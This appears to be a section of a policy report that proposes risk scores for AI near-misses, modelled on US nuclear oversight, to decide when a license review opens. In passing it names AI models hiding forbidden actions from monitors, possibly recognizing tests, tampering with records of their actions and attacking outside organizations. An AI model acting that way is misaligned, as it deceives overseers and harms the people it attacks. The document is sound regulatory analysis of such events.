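An analyst should report a range because no single figure is very reliable. Suppose that in the water supply example, the failure probabilities for the two groups of staff could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the probability for the login checks by a factor of three. If all three errors were in the same direction, the score could be as low as 0.0005 or as high as 0.072. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because they would partly cancel. If each probability's range also has a 90 percent chance of containing the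 true value, the 90 percent range for the score is about 0.0014 to 0.026.

A sensitivity test shows which input to investigate first. Doubling any of the three probabilities doubles the score, so evidence is most valuable for the login checks, whose probability has the widest range. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells its analysts to run such tests on the main uncertainties whenever they can.

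Two analysts can report the same range even if one reran the event a thousand times and the other asked three colleagues. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes how an assessor can express uncertainty as a probability, even without a long record of events, and add a judgment of the "strength of knowledge" behind it. Decision makers can then see whether to act or to gather more data first.

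The ranking of events is often more reliable than their absolute scores. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree about which measure would reduce it most. Rankings are most reliable when the events share their most uncertain input. For the warnings at OpenAI, adding the observation from May to the alert of 27 June raised the score twentyfold. If Hugging Face's defenses were twice as likely to fail as the calculation assumed, the scores with and without the May observation would both double, and their order would stay the same.

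Unrelated events are harder to rank. The weakened weapons filter scored 0.016, ahead of the water supply attack at 0.006. But if people made serious attempts to get weapons help only a fifth as often as assumed, the filter would score 0.003 and rank below the attack. Murray and colleagues had human experts assess only one of their nine attacks, so their study can't show whether human and simulated experts would rank the nine alike.

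If the analyst cannot defend any probability, they can count the barriers that remained and use the count to place the near-miss on an ordered scale. Barriers that one cause could disable should count as one, so two filters built on the same model should count once if the same jailbreak defeats both. This rule corrects a weakness of aviation's fixed weights. Governments already use ordered scales for very different dangers. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which puts pandemics and cyberattacks on a single grid of likelihood and impact.

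### Which AI events can bear a number

An analyst can justify a numerical score for an event if they have evidence for every probability that matters to the score. In practice, this requires either testers who can rerun the event or reliable logs from the developer.

| Event | What the analyst can find out | Suitable result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks a real company during a test, and the developer has kept the same version | Testers can replay the agent's decisions and attack a copy of the company's defenses | A number with a range |
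| A faulty permission setting exposes files, with complete logs | The developer can count the sessions and test the remaining barriers | A number with a range |
| A project's maintainer rejects an agent's malicious code | Nobody can measure how often that person would have accepted it | An ordered rating |
| A filter against weapons requests weakens for 90 days | Testers can measure the filter, but few data exist on serious attackers | An ordered rating |
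| A model hides forbidden actions and may recognize tests | Its behavior in tests may not match its behavior elsewhere | Neither |
| Agents may have altered the records of what they did | The analyst cannot tell which barriers failed | Neither, until someone recovers the facts |

Few recent events clearly belong in the first two rows. For Anthropic's internal research model, replays supplied one of the three probabilities in the score, but the chance that the agent could go on to control an important system remained a guess. Until someone tests that chance, an ordered rating would be less misleading than a score of 0.04. The two events at the bottom of the table are among the most worrying, but a regulator that acted only on scores would be least able to act on them because it would know the least about them.

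Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all five combine risk estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. An AI regulator could likewise require an investigation whenever a model hides forbidden actions from its monitors or agents tamper with the records, even if no one can calculate a score.

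## Setting the score that opens a license review

The NRC has three programs that score reactor events by risk, but none of them directly opens a license review. An AI regulator that wants a score to open one will have to design that step itself, though it can borrow from all three programs.

| Program | What analysts score | Must the licensee be at fault? | What the score leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
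| Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program | Initiating events and degraded conditions | No | Trend analyses and reports to Congress |
| Significance Determination Process | Degraded conditions caused by a licensee's failing | Yes | A change in the level of oversight |
| Reactive inspection decisions | Significant events and degraded conditions, within days | No | The type of inspection team, if any |

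### How colors change a plant's oversight

The Significance Determination Process comes closest to a license trigger. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter that governs it, inspectors must first identify a *performance deficiency*, a failing by the licensee that caused the degraded condition. A broken safety pump is not a deficiency in itself, but failing to write an adequate maintenance procedure for it is. The NRC then gives the finding a color according to how much the condition raised the risk of core damage:

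| Color | Increase in core damage frequency per year | What the color means |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Performance is acceptable |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million | Acceptable, but outside the normal range of risk |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million | Still acceptable, but with a significantly smaller safety margin |
| Red | More than 100 in a million | The loss of safety margin may be unacceptable |

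The ASP Program treats the same limits as values of ΔCDP.

The colors help place each reactor in one of five columns, which the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) describes. A white finding normally moves a reactor from Column 1 to Column 2, where inspectors review the licensee's account of the cause. A yellow finding moves it to Column 3, where the licensee must also consider whether its safety culture contributed, and the NRC independently checks how far the problem extends. According to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), regional offices handle the extra scrutiny in Columns 2 and 3, and headquarters becomes involved in Columns 4 and 5. The NRC can go as far as ordering a plant to shut down. If managers want to depart from the responses listed for a column, the agency's executive director must approve the change and inform the Commission.

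An event can start this process without causing harm. In one letter to a licensee, the NRC described a reactor that lost cooling during a maintenance shutdown. The operators restored cooling before the water came close to boiling, and the event had no actual safety consequence. But no automatic injection systems were available and the containment was not functional, so the NRC provisionally rated the finding above green.

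The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) complained that the process let reactors stay too long in the worse columns. Even at its success story, the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, all three reactors spent more than four years of the process's first decade outside the best column. An AI regulator that used similar steps should set a deadline for the developer to fix the problem or move to the next step.

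### Quick scores that ignore fault

The NRC aims to settle a finding's color within 255 days of identifying the problem. Its estimates after an event, which help it decide on an inspection, take only days. Under the NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), analysts calculate the CCDP for these estimates whether or not the licensee did anything wrong. A higher estimate justifies a more senior team, from a special inspection team up to an incident investigation team. The ranges for the teams overlap, so managers can consider an estimate's uncertainty when choosing a team.

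When an event does not fit the plant models, managers use a fixed list, which includes exceeding a safety limit in the plant's operating rules and any event that is too complex or too poorly understood. This list still leaves room for inconsistent judgment. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2023) recommended a well-defined screening process with worked examples and wanted the NRC to publish its screening decisions whenever possible.

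Reactive inspections are a better model for AI than the colors, because a regulator can act before it knows whose fault an event was.

### Independence from licensing, and from blame

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says precursor scores help it assess how well its own programs work. Its 1998 rule that precursor analysis must stay independent of licensing protects that use, because licensing staff would find it hard to be impartial when a high score could cast doubt on a license they had approved.

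By contrast, the NRC decides on the color and on enforcement in a single process, as its *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2024) explains. The agency has therefore tried both arrangements, and the scores it kept separate from licensing are the ones that cover events without fault.

The risk an event creates often doesn't match how much the licensee is at fault. Inspectors could not blame the licensee for the failed generator at Sequoyah, while other licensees break rules without creating much risk. When no performance deficiency caused a dangerous condition, the NRC may have to respond in other ways, such as writing new rules.

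The same will happen with AI. A developer could take every precaution known at the time and still release a model with a jailbreak that defeats its filters, and attackers could exploit it just as easily as if the developer had been careless. The score that opens a review should therefore measure danger and leave the question of fault to the review.

### The 2026 changes to reactor oversight

On 26 March 2026, the NRC (2026) announced that it would cut routine inspection hours by about 38 percent, citing the industry's strong performance, a presidential order and a 2024 law. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports the staff's estimate that annual hours would fall from 2,018 to 1,245, a drop that includes some changes from the year before. Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors.

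The staff proposed an engineering inspection every year, but the Commission went further and chose one every three years, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. The Commission also cut security inspections by about half and changed the screening of minor problems, so inspectors will record fewer green findings.

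Two changes earlier in the year affect what the colors trigger. Several white findings together no longer put a plant in Column 3. A white finding also no longer moves a plant out of Column 1 if the licensee identified the problem itself, although inspectors still check how the licensee dealt with it. The NRC hopes this will encourage licensees to look for their own problems.

The staff reviewed the record of precursors since 2000, among other data, before recommending fewer inspections. Precursor scores can influence oversight of the whole industry even though they do not affect any one license. But inspections also find precursors, as one did at Waterford in 2024. If the number of precursors falls after inspections are cut, the NRC will not know how much of the fall reflects fewer precursors occurring rather than fewer being found. An AI regulator should publish its inspection hours beside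 its count of precursors.

The Commission also decided that its staff can generally make future changes to the oversight process without a Commission vote. If an AI regulator could loosen its license trigger by editing a staff manual, developers would lobby it to do so. The law should at least require the regulator to publish and explain any change.

### Why penalties can dry up reports

Aviation relies heavily on people reporting their own mistakes. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that international rules require investigators to examine near-misses without assigning blame. Wei and Heim count eight voluntary reporting programs at the FAA, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

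Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs and the threat of a fine deters voluntary reports. They suggest a separate system for each. They also cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. That rate is high, but a pilot has little to fear from reporting a bird strike, whereas a developer that reports a near-miss could lose its license.

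A simple model shows what would make reporting worthwhile. Let *C* be what a license review costs the developer, *q* the chance that the regulator discovers a hidden event, and *F* the extra penalty for hiding it. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

C < q × (C + F), or F > C × (1 − q) ÷ q

If the regulator discovers one hidden event in five, the penalty must be more than four times the cost of the review to deter hiding. If it discovers nine in ten, a penalty of about a ninth of the cost is enough. The American nuclear regulator is in the second position because it has inspectors at every plant. An AI regulator could discover more hidden events by auditing developers' logs and taking reports from the organizations that agents attack.

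Aviation's reporting protections mostly cover individuals, whereas an AI license belongs to a company, so the law can treat the company and its employees differently. The company would have a duty to report, as reactor licensees do, and its employees could report in confidence. After a confidential report, the regulator would demand the company's records and score the event from those, without using the report against the employee who made it. The information would still reach officials with the power to act, unlike the pilots' warnings about turbulence behind Boeing 757s.

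The regulator could also copy the NRC's new treatment of white findings and not count an event with a low or moderate score toward a license review if the developer found and reported it. Events with high scores should always count, because otherwise a developer could avoid any review by reporting promptly.

### Why the reactor thresholds do not transfer

The NRC's thresholds of one in a million and one in 1,000 suit a program that covers one type of accident, handles a few hundred reports a year, and uses models that analysts have refined for decades.

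The right threshold depends on how many events fall below it. Suppose a regulator wants the events it does not review to cause no more than one accident per century on average, or 0.01 a year. A cautious threshold is then:

threshold = tolerable accidents per year ÷ unreviewed events per year

The threshold is 2 in 10,000 with 50 unreviewed events a year, and 2 in a million with 5,000. The formula is cautious because it treats every unreviewed event as if it scored just below the threshold. No regulator can do this calculation for AI yet, because nobody knows how many events would pass the screening.

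The earlier worked examples for AI used invented inputs and mostly scored between 3 in 10,000 and 5 in 100. A threshold of one in a million would have sent all of them to a license review. Analysts could also rarely defend an AI score that low, because one overlooked common-cause failure can raise it a hundredfold.

The regulator should run a trial before it attaches consequences to scores. The NRC's manual advises testing a new significance process on examples, preferably real ones, and considering a pilot. An AI regulator could score a year of reports and count how many reviews each possible threshold would open. It could also check whether each threshold would open a review for the events that experienced investigators think deserved one.

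### Four kinds of trigger

A *single threshold* is the easiest trigger to explain. But if the limit is 0.01, an event that scores 0.0099 has no consequences, while one that scores 0.0101 puts the license in question. Developers would dispute any assumption that could move an event across the line.

*Graduated bands* make each dispute matter less, because neighboring bands lead to similar responses. The limits in this table are placeholders, and the scores come from the earlier examples:

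| Score | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | Keep a record | A filter against weapons requests weakens for 90 minutes (about 1 in 90,000) |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | The developer explains the cause and the repair in writing | A maintainer rejects an agent's malicious code (3 in 10,000) |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Inspection | Staff stop an agent's attack on a water supply (6 in 1,000) |
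| Above 1 in 100 | License review | The same filter weakens for 90 days (16 in 1,000) |

The bands can also include events that have no defensible probability. The NRC uses a flow chart to sort security findings into its four colors, as set out in its *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026). For safety findings that its risk models cannot easily handle, it uses qualitative criteria, which its *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) explains. An AI regulator could assign its ordered ratings to bands in the same way.

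A *cumulative score* flags a developer with many moderate events. If ten independent events each score 2 in 1,000, their combined chance is about 2 percent. Together they would exceed the limit for a license review, although each alone would lead only to an inspection.

Adding up scores also adds up their errors, and overestimates change the total more than underestimates do. If an event's true score is 0.001, an overestimate by a factor of ten adds 0.009 to the total, while an underestimate by the same factor removes only 0.0009. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the average score is about 14 times the true value, even though half of the scores are too low. A total of many such scores would make almost any busy developer look dangerous.

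Counting events by cause is more reliable. The NRC does this to track recurring weaknesses across a plant. It identifies a "theme" when a year's findings include at least 20 that involve human performance or 12 that involve finding and fixing problems, whatever the color of each finding. According to Gomez and colleagues, EU rules similarly require financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. However, a count can make the developer that reports most diligently look the worst.

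A *fixed list* of triggering events needs no scores. Gomez and colleagues use one in a proposal for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Their eight criteria sort incidents into "escalate", "alert" (for sharing information or offering help) and "discard". Three kinds of event escalate at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
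- a model's weights leave the developer's secure storage
- the developer loses control of a model

The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any occurrence of smallpox, regardless of the number of cases.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified as alerts and three qualified for neither. In one of the alerts, security researchers needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where they found about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was minor, but attackers could have done severe or catastrophic damage. Under the proposal, a near-miss that is not on the list cannot rank higher than an alert. That limit may be reasonable for international coordination, but it is too weak for licensing, where the closest near-misses are most worth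 reviewing.

The test also shows that a strict entry condition can exclude a warning. The criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A regulator should keep such a report open until investigators have checked whether it was. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the ten incidents differently.

The three immediate triggers resemble the markers for AI accidents, so by the time one applies, the event may already be an accident rather than a near-miss. A list for license reviews should add earlier events that call for an investigation even without a score, such as hiding a forbidden action or tampering with records.

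The best design combines a short fixed list with graduated bands, and scores events with the same cause together. Very frequent minor events need another method. Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, where the trigger is an abnormal change in the rate of events. If a service normally blocks about 3,000 forbidden actions a month, chance alone would usually change the total by less than 110, so a rise of 300 needs explaining. The regulator has to set the normal level itself, because otherwise each developer will choose one that suits it.

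### How often a threshold raises a false alarm

Suppose again that a typical score is wrong by a factor of ten, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that an event crosses the threshold is

P(crosses) = P(Z > log₁₀(threshold ÷ true score))

where *Z* is a random value from the standard bell curve. An event whose true score is a tenth of the threshold crosses it when *Z* is above 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. At a hundredth of the threshold, the chance is about 2 percent.

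Minor events greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so even these seemingly low rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that each year 1,000 events have a true score of one hundredth of the threshold, 100 have a score of one tenth of the threshold, and 10 dangerous events have a score of ten times the threshold. The minor events would produce about 39 false alarms, and 8 of the dangerous events would correctly trigger a review. Only 18 percent of the reviews would concern a dangerous event.

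| Rule for opening a review | Reviews a year | Reviews of dangerous events | Dangerous events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score above the threshold | 47 | 8 | 2 |
| One score above ten times the threshold | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| The average of two independent scores above the threshold | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| One score, with a typical error of a factor of three | 12 | 10 | Almost none |

Raising the threshold removes most false alarms but misses half of the dangerous events. Averaging two analysts' scores on a logarithmic scale works better, provided the analysts make different mistakes. If both rely on the same wrong failure rate for a filter, the second score adds little. Better evidence helps the most, so the regulator should spend its money on rerunning events and checking logs before debating where to set the threshold.

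The table also shows why a regulator should ask questions about a high score before imposing penalties. Under the simplest rule, a regulator that always suspended a license based on one high score would be wrong about four times out of five.

### Who calculates the score, and how a developer can contest it

Like a reactor licensee, the developer should supply records and comments and leave the scoring to the regulator. A separate unit within the regulator should do the scoring, and its staff should not report to the people who grant licenses. The licensing staff would receive each score automatically and have no power to change it. This would keep most of the independence that the Commission wanted in 1998.

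The unit would need two deadlines. It would produce a quick score within about ten days of a report to decide whether to open a review, then complete a fuller analysis during the review. The 255 days that the NRC allows for assigning a color would be far too long, because the developer might have replaced the model by then.

When the NRC provisionally rates a finding above green, the licensee can respond in writing or at a public conference. A panel then decides the rating and can lower it to green. A licensee that still disagrees may appeal if its case meets certain conditions. An AI developer should have similar rights, with three adjustments.

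A developer's challenge to a quick score should not delay the review. If the developer proves that a barrier was stronger than the analyst assumed, for example by letting testers rerun the event, the regulator can close the review early.

Second, hearings cannot always be public, since a full account of a jailbreak would help attackers. The NRC has the same problem with security findings. In its public letters, it discloses that a plant has at least one security finding above green, but not how many there are or how serious they are.

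The third adjustment addresses a bias in appeals. Developers will contest only the scores that are too high, so appeals won't correct scores that are too low. The regulator should rescore a random sample of the events it dismissed. An organization that an agent attacked should also be able to ask for a new score.

### What the developer must do while the review runs

A high score alone should not require a developer to disprove fault, because the score also depends on things the developer does not control. When an agent proposed malicious code in AISI's test, the incident would have scored fifty times higher if the agent had picked a widely used project. Under such a rule, a developer would look more blameworthy because of its model's choice of victim, or because a hospital had poor login checks. The best argument for the rule is that the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

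A narrower presumption is fairer. The developer would have to produce the logs the law requires it to keep. If it could not, the analyst would assume any barrier those logs should have covered had failed. Missing records would then raise the score, which would give developers a reason to keep good ones.

The NRC distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which use only a calculated number, from "risk-informed" ones, which also use other evidence. It describes its color process as risk-informed, and a license review should be too. The score opens the review, and the reviewers then ask whether the developer knew of the weakness, how quickly it responded and whether similar events had happened before.

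Whether to impose interim limits is a separate question, because a danger can continue during the review. Suppose an unrepaired condition has a 0.1 percent chance each day of causing an accident that costs $1 billion. Over a 30-day review, the chance of an accident is about 3 percent and the expected loss is about $30 million. If only one in five such scores is right and the other four conditions are harmless, the expected loss falls to about $6 million. Pausing one type of test for a month could easily cost less than that, but withdrawing a popular model would probably cost more.

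The regulator should therefore limit only the activity that relied on the failed barrier. The limit should lapse after a few weeks unless the regulator renews it, and end early once someone independent has checked the repair. In July 2026, limiting only OpenAI's hacking tests until an outsider had checked the network could have prevented the breach of Hugging Face.

### Whether to tie scores to licenses at all

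The strongest argument for tying license reviews to scores is that warnings often go to people who do not have to respond, as happened in Washington and at OpenAI. If a high score automatically opened a review, someone with authority would have to examine the warning and put an answer on record.

A published trigger also protects developers. Without one, a regulator might open a review because an event was in the news, and ignore a more dangerous event that journalists had missed.

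The strongest argument against tying license reviews to scores is that it could ruin the scores. Analysts can be candid about an uncertain estimate when it is only used to track a trend. Once a license depends on it, the developer's lawyers will attack every assumption, and analysts may favor figures that are easy to defend over those they believe. The NRC's color ratings, which do have consequences, already require a panel, the offer of a conference and a right of appeal. Developers might also write fewer things down, which would hurt safety research as well as regulation.

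This objection is convincing against any rule that lets a score decide the outcome, but weaker if the score only opens a review. The developer then loses less when a score is wrong and has less reason to hide the event.

The regulator can test whether that is true by comparing developers' reports with those from outsiders, such as organizations that an agent attacked. Before the trigger takes effect, developers might report 80 of every 100 events that outsiders report. If that number falls to 40 afterward, developers are probably hiding events, and the regulator should suspend the trigger or find a better way to detect unreported events.
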